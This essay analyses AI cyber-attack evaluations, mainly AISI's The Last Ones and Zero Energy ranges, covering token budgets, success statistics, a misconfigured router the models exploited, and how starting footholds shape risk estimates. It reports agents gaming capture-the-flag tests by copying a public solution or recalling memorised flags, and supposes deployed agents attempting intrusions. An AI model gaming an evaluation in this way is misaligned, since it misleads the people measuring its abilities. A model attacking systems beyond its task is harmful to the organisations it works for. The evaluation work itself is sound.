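The real range is unlikely to be this simple, but the example shows two ways to get from 30% to 60%. The agent might have become slightly more reliable at everything, which would help it on any network, or it might have learned to do one hard thing, which would help only on networks that require it.

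The Last Ones is a single task, so its results cannot separate these explanations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* could separate them for AISI's 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, and found that both applied. Newer models solved puzzles that older ones could not, and they also succeeded more consistently on the puzzles they were able to solve.

Even when an agent clearly gets stuck, it may be hard to tell why. GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall could mean the model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or that it can't sustain a long plan.

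### Second chances

It may seem implausible that any agent gets 96.3% of such steps right, given how often the agents in earlier experiments made mistakes. But an agent can usually try a step again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the agent has m attempts, it completes the step with probability

p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

For example, an agent might get each attempt right two times in three. The number of attempts it can afford per step then determines almost everything:

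| Attempts per step | Chance of completing a step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | about 1 in 430,000 |
| 2 | 88.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 30% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 88% |

With three attempts per step, this rather unreliable agent finishes as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, and with four it does slightly better than the later version. The formula favors the agent by assuming that each attempt is independent of the last. On the single Linux machines, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have gained little from extra attempts because it kept repeating the same failed command.

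### What a larger token budget buys

Token use adds up quickly because the model rereads the record of the run before each action. If the record averages 65,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, a budget of 100 million tokens allows about 1,500 actions, or nearly 50 per step. A budget of 10 million allows about five actions per step, and 2.5 million allows about one. A small budget can therefore make a long attack impossible even for an agent that knows how to do every part of it.

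Failure at a small token budget is therefore weak evidence that an agent would fail with a larger one. Suppose a capable agent would finish 60% of its runs with 100 million tokens but only 5% with 10 million. The probability of ten failures in a row would be about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) at the larger budget and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) at the smaller one.

AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under this limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

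Token budgets also complicate comparisons with older models on The Last Ones. In April, AISI had results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens. Several others, including Claude Opus 4.5, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so the average at 100 million is based on fewer runs for some models than for others.

More tokens do not help every model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured whether progress on this range had levelled off by the limit, using

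g = (score at 100 million − score at 50 million) / log₁₀ 2.

The score is the average percentage of steps completed, and g estimates how many percentage points a tenfold budget would add. The paper treats g below 1 as a plateau, which is a strict standard. With five runs, one extra step in a single run raises the average by 0.6 percentage points and g to about 2, so a plateau means no run got further in the second half of its budget.

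Of the five models in this analysis, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving at the limit. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it couldn't get any further. The later version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score. This is somewhat at odds with AISI's May post, which expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

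If the plateau is real, an attacker using the later Mythos Preview would do better to restart a stuck run than to extend it. Two independent runs, each with a 60% chance of success, would succeed at least once 84% of the time. For a model that is still improving at the limit, one longer run might be a better use of the same tokens. The paper compared the two strategies on other tasks in persistent environments, such as repairing software. On those tasks, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget was already large, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress.

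Runs with these budgets are inexpensive. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at $85, which is less than testing companies typically charge for an hour of a person's time. At the developers' advertised prices, the estimates are $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but the extra attempts are of little use if the model always stalls early.

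### What the milestones add

The range's nine milestones mark significant stages of the attack. If a score counted only finished runs, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 would look equally incapable, and testers would not have known that newer models were getting closer until one finished.

Partial scores are hard to compare because steps differ in difficulty. The six steps between GLM-5.2's average and Kimi K3's may represent more or less progress than the five between Kimi K3's and Mythos Preview's. Individual runs can also differ widely from the average. Kimi K3's average of 17 includes one run that completed all 32 steps, and the other nine averaged about 15. For a company, the milestone an intruder reaches may matter more than the number of steps, since an intruder might complete many steps without getting near anything valuable.

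Counting steps also works best if the agent follows the built-in route. With about 20 machines and many weaknesses, the network could contain a shorter route that the designers overlooked. An agent that found one could reach the database without completing several of the expected steps. Testers would notice this only by reading the record of the run, and they would then have to decide whether to give full marks for reaching the goal or partial marks for the steps completed.

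### How an agent reached the goal

A finished run shows that the agent obtained the data, but the agent might have done so without using the skill the test was supposed to measure. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) investigated how common this is on capture-the-flag puzzles. They ran six recent models on 240 puzzles from four public benchmarks and traced the origin of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered.

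Their software lists an agent's actions in order and labels each one with a stage of the attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness. It then finds the first action that successfully exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the target revealed the flag after the exploit, the agent earned it. If the flag appeared with no exploit before it, or only in the model's own reasoning, the success needs another explanation.

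| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In most of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it. Milner and colleagues counted 151 of these, and 17 in which the agent remembered the answer or looked it up. In one of the 17, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target and instead copied the flag from the organisers' public solution, which it found online. In another, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to analyse, but remarked that the puzzle was well known and gave the correct flag.

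Counting only flags that came from an attack lowered every model's score by between 17% and 23% and changed the models' ranking. The judgements about which flags counted are reasonably reliable. Two models from different companies labelled the runs, and security researchers who checked a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the successes labelled genuine.

A simple search for suspicious commands did not separate genuine successes from unsupported ones, because it flagged 28% of the genuine successes and 29% of the unsupported ones. The same command may be legitimate analysis in one run and a lucky look at an exposed answer in another, depending on what the agent had already done.

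These percentages probably do not apply to The Last Ones. A model is less likely to have memorised a range that AISI built itself, and a single exposed file is unlikely to let it skip 32 steps. But a shortcut past a few of the hardest steps would turn a typical failure into a success. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. With ten runs per model, reclassifying one run changes the finishing rate by ten percentage points.

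An agent could also take a shortcut by using what an earlier run left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same systems. If testers did not reset The Last Ones between runs, a later agent could start several steps ahead, and they could tell only from the record that its score overstated its skill.

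Reading the records by hand is slow because each run can use 100 million tokens. In October 2026, AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose which parts to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the original record.

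## Zero Energy, a hardened network with no built-in route

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. This simulated company network has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in an attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models still found a way through in every run they completed.

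### The company and its defences

AISI built the Zero Energy range with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. SpecterOps had built ranges for AISI before, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for them. SpecterOps also offers customers scenarios that test specific attack paths, according to the same source. Zero Energy's designers instead tried to build a secure network and left the agent to find any way through.

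The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Active Directory forests: one for ordinary corporate work, one for managing the network, and one for research and development. Separate forests help to contain an intruder, because an account in one has no rights in another unless an administrator grants them. The other protections include:

- single sign-on, which lets staff reach many systems through one login and leaves fewer passwords lying around
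- a dedicated workstation for administrators, which keeps their credentials off ordinary laptops
- signed or encrypted traffic between machines, which makes messages hard to read or alter on the way
- endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine and can block it.

The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no domain credentials. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove this by recovering the NT hash of the password for the domain's built-in Administrator account. A program can mark the test by comparing the agent's answer with the correct hash. The hash is 128 bits long, so the agent could not plausibly guess it.

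AISI gave the models this objective and no hints. The range had no internet connection, and AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI separately monitored their actions to keep them within the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*.

### Results

The table shows the published results, with 95% intervals calculated in the same way as for The Last Ones.

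| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | see below | none | none |

With no failures, the upper end of the interval is 100%. The lower end L is the success rate at which 12 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

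L¹² = 0.025, so L ≈ 73.5%.

A model that fails one run in five could therefore still have produced GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the problem could have hit any run. But slow runs are exposed to such problems for longer, and a slow run may be going badly. Counting it as a failure gives 11 successes in 12 runs, with an interval of 62% to nearly 100%, so leaving it out makes little difference to the conclusion.

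Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but doesn't give the number of attempts. That number matters for estimating the model's own success rate, since three failures would be compatible with a true rate as high as 71%, while 12 would rule out anything above about 26%. It matters much less for the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Even with only three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had just a 0.3% chance of failing them all if it were as good as GPT-6 Astra.

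Shorter tests had shown a smaller gap. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate on individual network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attack needed 32 such steps and allowed no retries, an agent with a 94% success rate on each step would finish only 14% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy may also have had a different cause, such as a single problem it could not solve.

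### Time, cost and a failed prediction

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took about three times as long. The median is a better guide for planning an attack or a defence, because the fastest of 12 runs partly reflects luck.

No GPT-6.2 Astra runs failed, so each success cost AISI only the price of one run. If the true success rate were at the bottom of the interval, a success would cost about $229 on average, treating the median as a typical run cost. This figure excludes the cost of the staff needed to run the test, as does the price of the five-step chain on AISI's cloud platform.

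The median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least six of the 12 runs must have used that many or more, so a limit of 50 million would have cut the score to six of 12 or fewer. A limit of 10 million, which AISI once set for older models on The Last Ones, would probably have left almost no successes. The perfect score on Zero Energy therefore depends on the attacker having a large token budget.

GPT-6.2 Astra used less than half the time and money of GPT-6 Astra, though their success rates are indistinguishable. Once models solve a range every time, time and cost are the only headline measures that can still improve.

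AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that the institute had expected it to last much longer. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI had revised its forecasts upwards all year, but progress was still faster than predicted. The range took five months to build, and GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after AISI reported the first completed run on The Last Ones, so a range this difficult can be out of date almost as soon as it is ready.

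### What changes without a built-in route

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy might have had no complete route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* cites a summary by another outlet, Madrobot, which says that the NCSC's review found none. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, its failures would have been as hard to interpret as a fruitless search of the cloud platform. The Astra models' successes proved that at least one route existed, so the lack of a route can't explain the older model's failures.

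Scoring is also harder because the designers have no list of steps. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 steps on average, so its partial progress could be measured. A score of zero on Zero Energy could mean that the agent never obtained a credential or that it stopped just short of the final hash.

Testers could award partial marks for privileges instead, such as obtaining the first working credential or taking control of the first machine or forest. But this would favour some routes over others. An agent that reached the research domain without taking over the corporate forest would lose marks even though its route was more efficient. Testers could also build a permission graph from the successful runs and use it to score the failed ones, although the graph would contain only the routes that agents had already found.

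The 12 successes could come from very reliable work on one path or from less reliable work on several. If all the successful runs followed one route with 32 equally hard steps, even a true success rate of 73.5% would require the agent to complete each step 99% of the time. But if the network had three separate routes and the agent had a 60% chance on each, it could try them in turn and succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Comparing the paths across runs would help distinguish these explanations.

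An unplanned route also protects better against memorisation. Nobody could have published a solution to Zero Energy before the tests, because the designers did not have one. A model could still have learned general techniques from its training data, but it had to work out where to apply them.

Every success on Zero Energy uses a path the designers did not intend, so testers cannot penalize an agent for leaving the expected route. They still have to ask whether the weaknesses it used were part of the fictional company's network or came from a mistake in the test. They had to ask this on Zero Energy because a router was faulty.

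### Research in the middle of an attack

Both Astra models behaved in ways that AISI says it had not seen on any earlier range. When they encountered hardened services, they formed hypotheses about how the services worked and ran experiments they had designed to test those hypotheses. They also combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that this work drew on protocol analysis (studying the rules machines use to communicate), the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography.

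Even an agent that knows many attack techniques needs to experiment on a hardened network, because the usual techniques mostly fail there. The agent has to find out why a technique failed and whether a change to it might succeed. On a practice network such as GOAD, by contrast, a known technique will probably work if the matching weakness is present.

A failed experiment can mean that the idea was wrong or that the agent tested it badly. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its idea about a service is right, but its tool is so unreliable that half of its tests fail even when the idea is right. After one failed test, the probability drops to

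(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%,

and after three failed tests it is about 3%. With a better tool that misses only one time in ten, a single failed test lowers it to about 2%. Repairing a tool can therefore save a lot of time, because the agent can abandon a wrong idea after one test instead of three. Happe and Cito's agent, by contrast, often went back to the same dead end more than five times in a row.

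In 2025, the same agent had already written programs to decrypt a password it had found, but they did not work. The change seems to be that the Astra models could use their experiments and tools to get through a network that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI changed both the range and the models, so its observation does not show how much of the behaviour is new to the models. An agent has little reason to study a protocol in depth if an easier weakness is available, and earlier ranges contained such weaknesses on purpose. The records of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on Zero Energy would be a useful comparison. If that model also ran experiments but learned little from them, the difficulty of the range probably prompted the behaviour, and the newer models were better at learning from their experiments.

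The results are relevant to how OpenAI classifies its models. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can do either of two things. The first is to develop, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

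Zero Energy resembles the second condition, and AISI considers that the models' behaviour supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. But an end-to-end attack includes getting into the network, and the models skipped part of that step.

### The accidental foothold

AISI meant the agent to start outside the protected part of the network. From the Kali machine, it would first have had to compromise one of the company's external hosts, which outsiders can reach. It could then have used that host to approach the protected internal services and the domain controllers.

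The range's router was supposed to enforce this boundary, but it was misconfigured. An agent on the Kali machine could make its connections appear to come from inside the network, and the router let them through. The models could therefore reach the internal services and domain controllers without compromising any external host. Diario TI reports that AISI's review of the range had missed the error.

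The models still had no credentials. They could contact an internal server but not log in to it, and they had no account for reading the directory. AISI describes this as unintentionally starting "from a position of assumed compromise". Happe and Cito's agent on GOAD had a similar foothold, with a place on the network but no account.

On a permission graph, the network was meant to have a rule that grants an internal connection only after an external host is compromised. The router error added a second rule that grants the same connection from the starting position alone. The later steps did not change, including finding a first credential and reaching the research forest.

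Help Net Security's quotation from AISI's technical report suggests that the models had to disguise their connections to use the access. On a real network, noticing such a fault would count as finding a weakness, and careless router settings also occur outside test ranges. But this does not prove that the models can get past a well-built perimeter, because the fault let them bypass the external hosts meant to block them.

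A real break-in would also have left the agent in a somewhat different position. An intruder who controls an external host may find saved passwords, configuration files or a service account on it, none of which the Kali machine provided. But that host might have reached only one or two internal services, whereas the router error opened a way to the domain controllers as well.

The error affects some conclusions more than others:

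| Claim | After the router error |
|---|---|
| The models can take over the research domain from inside the network without a credential | Still supported |
| They can do so without a built-in route or hints | Still supported |
| The Astra models are much better at this task than GPT-5.6 Sol | Still supported, if all three models faced the same router |
| The models can break in through the external hosts | Not tested |
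| The network would have fallen if the router had worked as intended | Unknown |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also weaker if the older model never noticed the router error, because some of its failures may then have happened at the network boundary rather than inside. It would have faced a harder test than the models that did notice. The difference in ability would still be real, but not necessarily a difference in the ability to extend access from inside the network.

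If a model got an internal foothold in only half of its attempts from outside, it would reach the goal in at most half of them, however well it performed after that.

### What else made the test easier or harder

AISI's technical report lists several other ways Zero Energy differed from a real company network. Some helped the models, some made their work harder, and the effect of others is unclear.

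| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Some Windows protections were off, including Credential Guard | Made stolen credentials easier to obtain |
| The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Left open any flaws that those updates fixed |
| Nobody responded to alerts | Let the agent keep trying after it triggered one |
| There were no cloud services | Removed both a possible obstacle and a possible way in |
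| There were no real users | Left nobody to deceive and fewer everyday mistakes to find |
| There were no neglected old systems | Removed some of the easiest targets |

Credential Guard keeps credentials in an isolated part of a Windows machine, so even an intruder with administrator rights has trouble reading them. AISI switched it off, along with related protections, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This practical limit of the simulation matters because intruders often move through a Windows domain with stolen credentials. Credential Guard does not protect the domain controllers' list of accounts, so it would mainly have obstructed the earlier parts of an attack.

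The effect of the missing updates is harder to judge. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the network was at least two months behind. Many companies take that long to install updates, but a well-run one might be faster. How much the gap matters depends on whether any successful path used a flaw that a later update had fixed. Rerunning the models on an updated copy would settle this.

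Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which had no defences, this one had automated endpoint protection. However, it had no security operations centre (a team that watches for intruders and responds to them), and no AI system did that job. The models therefore had to get past automatic blocks, but nobody would close an account or disconnect a machine while they worked. Irregular's September evaluation suggests that evading detection may be a weak point for the models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of the evaluation's evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra did better at attacking networks.

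Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy was well defended, but not as well as it could have been, because Credential Guard was off and a router was faulty. A longer run or a larger token budget might also explain part of the difference.

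Taking over a whole research domain from an administrator's hash is realistic, but AISI acknowledges that the goal was narrow. The agent did not have to identify valuable research data, copy it out, stay in the network for weeks or disrupt anything.

### Why AISI calls the result a minimum

AISI thinks the models could perform better on Zero Energy with improved scaffolding, larger budgets or a person steering the agent. The tests did not cover how useful the models would be to a human attacker, although attackers may work alongside them more often than leave them to work alone. AISI also takes the new research behaviour as a sign that the models can do more than the test showed.

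These arguments are plausible. Scaffolding made a large difference on GOAD, although it also supplied some of the techniques there. A person could have stopped the agent from pursuing a bad idea for hours. An attacker would normally have internet access and could download tools that the models had to build or repair.

The success rate cannot rise above 100%, so improvements on this network, from this starting point, would appear mainly as shorter or cheaper runs. To find out how much more the models can do, AISI needs a harder range, or one that records how they cope with a stronger defence.

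The result is also a minimum only under the test's conditions. Turning on Credential Guard, repairing the router or adding a team that responds to alerts could each lower the models' success rate, while a better scaffold could raise it. The published runs do not show which effect would be larger.

### Testing entry and expansion separately

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version of Zero Energy. According to Mathur, AISI will also test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It expects to test models from other developers in future.

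With the two positions, AISI could estimate how much of the difficulty lies in getting in. For example, suppose a model succeeds in all 12 runs from inside but in only five of 12 from outside. If a successful break-in leaves the agent with the same access as the internal start, it broke in about

(5/12) / (12/12) ≈ 42%

of the time. Twelve runs would leave a wide margin, since five successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 72%. AISI could get more from the same runs by recording when each agent first reaches an internal service. An agent that broke in but failed later would then count as a success at entry.

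Agents should also have the same token budget for work inside the network from either starting position. Otherwise, an agent that used most of its tokens breaking in would seem worse at extending its access than one that started inside.

If no model succeeds from outside, AISI will again be unable to tell whether the models lacked the skill or the network had no way in, because repairing the router may have closed the only one. Success from the inside position would prove that the rest of the route still exists, but not that an attacker could get inside to start it. AISI could then give human experts plenty of time to attack the external hosts, or add a known weakness to one host and check whether the agent finds it. Adding a weakness would give the network a built-in way in but leave the rest of the route unplanned.

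## How the starting point changes what a result means

The table compares the five cases. Designers put the *planted* weaknesses there on purpose, while the *unplanted* ones were accidents.

| Case | Starting access | Credentials held | Weaknesses | Defences | Budget | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Linux machine | Command line on the target | An ordinary user's account | One planted on each machine | Secure settings apart from the planted flaw | 20 rounds per run | Best model became root in 120 of 120 runs |
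| GOAD (2025 study) | The agent's own machine on the network | None | Planted | Deliberately weak | 2 hours per run | At least one account in each of 6 runs |
| AISI's cloud platform | Command line on a developer's virtual machine | An ordinary researcher's account | Unplanted | Same as the live platform, with monitoring | Under £1,000 in tokens for the whole project | A five-step chain to other users' data |
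| The Last Ones | A position on the network | None | Planted, with a 32-step route | No active defenders | 100 million tokens per run | Later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | A position on the network, with more internal access than planned | None | Unplanted | Hardened, with automatic blocking but nobody responding | Median run used 73 million tokens | Best model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs |

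All these agents started inside the system with instructions to gain more access, and none of the published reports mentions a defender shutting one out. The tests had little else in common. Their goals ranged from root on one machine to control of a research domain, and the researchers measured budgets in rounds, hours, tokens or pounds. The 40-percentage-point gap between the 100% on the Linux machines and the 60% on The Last Ones therefore doesn't show how much more an ordinary account helps an agent than a position on a network does.

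The agents in the table started with either an ordinary account (on the Linux machines and the cloud platform) or a network position without credentials (in the other three cases). None started from outside or with administrator rights.

The closest thing to a comparison of starting points comes from two studies that used GOAD. Dos Santos's agents started with an ordinary account and were more successful than Happe and Cito's agent, which started without one. But dos Santos's agents also had newer models, written playbooks and eight hours instead of two, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the account.

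### From a test result to an overall risk

A success rate from an assumed-breach test is the probability of reaching the goal given the foothold. AISI stated this condition when it described its earlier ranges as networks "where initial access has already been gained". Short summaries can easily omit the condition. For example, the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a network with no planted route, but does not mention where the attack starts.

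An estimate of the overall risk has to add up all the ways an attack could begin:

overall risk = Σ P(f) × P(goal | f) × P(not stopped | f)

The sum runs over the possible footholds f. P(f) is the chance that f is the attacker's first position inside, so each attack counts only once. The tests estimate P(goal | f), the chance of reaching the goal from f if nobody intervenes. The last factor is the chance that no defender stops the attacker on the way.

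AISI acknowledges that its results leave out the other two factors. In a passage Mathur quotes, it says an attacker would still need to obtain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. The NCSC's Peter Haigh also said that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first factor matters. Suppose a model reaches the goal in 90% of its runs from inside a company's network, and nobody tries to stop it. If an outside attacker gets in one time in ten, the chance of success from start to finish is

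0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.

The figure stays at 90% for a dishonest employee or an AI agent that the company itself has deployed, because both are already inside.

The 90% applies only to employees and agents that try. Most employees never do, and a deployed agent might try very rarely, so a company would also need to know how often attempts happen. Even rare attempts could matter if an agent does a lot of work. An agent that tried in one task out of 100,000 would make about ten attempts in a million tasks, and about nine would succeed.

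Outside attackers can try more than once too. Ten independent attempts, each with a 9% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, because a perimeter that blocks the first may block the rest for the same reason.

With several footholds, the calculation might look like this. All the numbers are again invented.

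| First foothold | Chance of having it | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of not being stopped | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network position without credentials | 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary account | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Administrator session | 1% | 100% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Total | | | | 5.7% |

Nearly four-fifths of the risk comes from the ordinary account. If a new model raised the chance of reaching the goal from that account to 100%, the total would rise by only half a percentage point. If the model instead doubled the chance of stealing an ordinary account, the total would rise by 4.5 points. An assumed-breach test would detect only the first change.

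ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* covers the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. This figure helps show which footholds are worth testing, but not how often attackers obtain them, because it is a share of incidents rather than attempts.

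Intruders who get in through phishing or misuse of valid accounts often start with somebody's account. The agents on The Last Ones and Zero Energy had to find their first credential themselves, so in that respect they had a harder start than many real intruders.

### Footholds from weak to strong

The main footholds form a rough order, from weakest to strongest:

| Foothold | What the agent has | What it still has to do |
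|---|---|---|
| Outside | Access to whatever the organisation exposes to the internet | Get in, then do everything below |
| Network position without credentials | Contact with internal machines, but no way to log in | Obtain a first credential |
| Ordinary account | A login and a place on the network | Find a path to higher privileges |
| Administrator session | Control of a machine where an administrator is logged in | Recognise the opportunity, then obtain and use the administrator's credential |

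The order works only if each foothold includes everything in the ones above it. A password for an employee's webmail, for example, does not fit. Someone who uses it from the internet can read the employee's messages, which a network position alone does not allow, but unlike someone with a network position, they may be unable to contact any internal machine.

For footholds that do fit, the permission graph explains the order. If S and T are sets of starting privileges, and R(S) and R(T) are everything an attacker can reach from them, then

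S ⊆ T implies R(S) ⊆ R(T).

An attacker who starts with more privileges can use every rule available to one who starts with fewer. This again assumes that attackers never lose a privilege.

A strong foothold leaves fewer steps, but the agent still has to complete them. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from administrative footholds, and they still failed often, largely because of badly formed commands, unstable test environments and mistakes in handling credentials. The paper also describes the start as "low-privilege" in one place, so listing the exact privileges in a specification is safer than relying on a label.

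An AI agent's own working permissions can fall almost anywhere in this order:

- An agent running in an isolated environment without credentials has a network position at most.
- A coding agent with a command line on a developer's machine has roughly an ordinary account, like the attacker in AISI's cloud exercise.
- An agent that maintains a company's servers may have administrator rights from the start.

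An office assistant that can only read mail and edit a calendar is harder to classify. It has an account but no command line, so it can't scan the network or run security tools.

A shared agent may also have a combination of permissions that no employee has. Suppose an assistant can read salary files for the personnel department and send messages to the whole company for the communications team. If some further access requires both permissions, neither team could get it alone, but the agent could get it immediately. Testing the agent from a typical employee's account would miss this path, so testers should use the agent's actual permissions.

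### Why failure from a weak foothold is weak evidence of safety

In the office example, all seven rules require a privilege that someone in the company already has. An agent with only a network position can't use any of them, so it would fail to reach the payroll data however often it tried. With the clerk's account, it would have two paths to that data.

A repair can look complete for the same reason. Deleting the payroll manager's saved login protects the data from an agent that starts as the clerk. But an intruder who starts on the manager's laptop while she is logged in already has her account and a link to the payroll network, so the intruder can open the payroll database in one step.

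If every route from a network position goes through an ordinary account, and the agent ends up with the same access as one that started with that account, then

P(goal | network position) = P(gets account | network position) × P(goal | account).

When the first factor is close to zero, the agent almost never gets far enough for the test to measure the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for example, don't show that it would also have failed if AISI had given it an employee's account. It may have failed only because it couldn't obtain a first credential.

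An agent that succeeds from a weak starting point can probably succeed from a stronger one too. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy's research domain 12 times after starting without credentials. It could very likely do the same if it started with an ordinary account, since it could ignore the account and repeat what worked.

If an agent fails many times from an administrator session, it will probably also fail from an ordinary account on the same network. Someone who wants to argue that a network is safe should therefore start the agent from the strongest foothold that a real intruder or a deployed agent might have there. A test meant to show that a model is dangerous should start from a weak foothold instead.

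### Whether testers should grant the foothold

Human testers face the same choice. Happe and Cito contrast assumed-breach tests with red-team exercises, in which testers often start outside the company's network, hide from the defenders and pursue a single goal. Assumed-breach testers try to find as many weaknesses as possible, but they still have to combine them, because many become visible only after an earlier one has given the testers more access.

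Hand argues that attackers will eventually get in, and Happe and Cito agree. That is one reason to give the agent a foothold at the start. Skipping the break-in also saves time.

For AI agents, this saving can be large. Suppose an agent gets in one time in ten, and the testers want to see ten attempts at the inside stage. They would need about 100 runs if the agent started outside, but only ten if it started inside. If every run cost $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, they would spend $16,800 instead of $1,680.

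Starting inside also makes models much easier to compare. Suppose one model reaches the goal from inside 90% of the time and another does so 45% of the time. About 16 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both models also had to break in first and succeeded at that 10% of the time, their overall success rates would be 9% and 4.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would take about 490 runs of each.

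Critics can reply that these savings come from not testing the defences that may protect the company best. A firm with few exposed systems, careful staff and strong login checks might keep out 99 attackers in 100. An assumed-breach test would give it the same score as a careless firm with an identical internal network.

Testers can estimate an agent's chance of completing a whole attack by separately measuring how often it breaks in and multiplying that by its success rate from the granted foothold. This works for a single network if the foothold matches what a successful break-in would provide. The estimate can be badly wrong when both rates are averages across many companies, because a company with a weak perimeter probably has weak internal defenses too.

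For example, suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful, again with invented numbers:

| Company | Chance of entry | Chance of reaching the goal from inside | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 18% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Careful | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | 10% | 50% | 8.2% |

Multiplying the average chance of entry by the average chance of success from inside gives 5%, but the true average chance of both is 8.2%. This is because attackers get into careless companies more often and are also more likely to succeed once inside them. Multiplying an industry-wide entry rate by a success rate from an average network would therefore underestimate the risk.

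The other main objection is that testers choose one foothold, which may be unusual. Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary accounts and only 30 of them have an attack path to the goal. A test from one random account would miss these paths 97% of the time, and five random accounts would include at least one of the 30 only about 14% of the time. If the testers instead picked an account they already suspected, they might find a path at once and give the impression that any employee could follow it.

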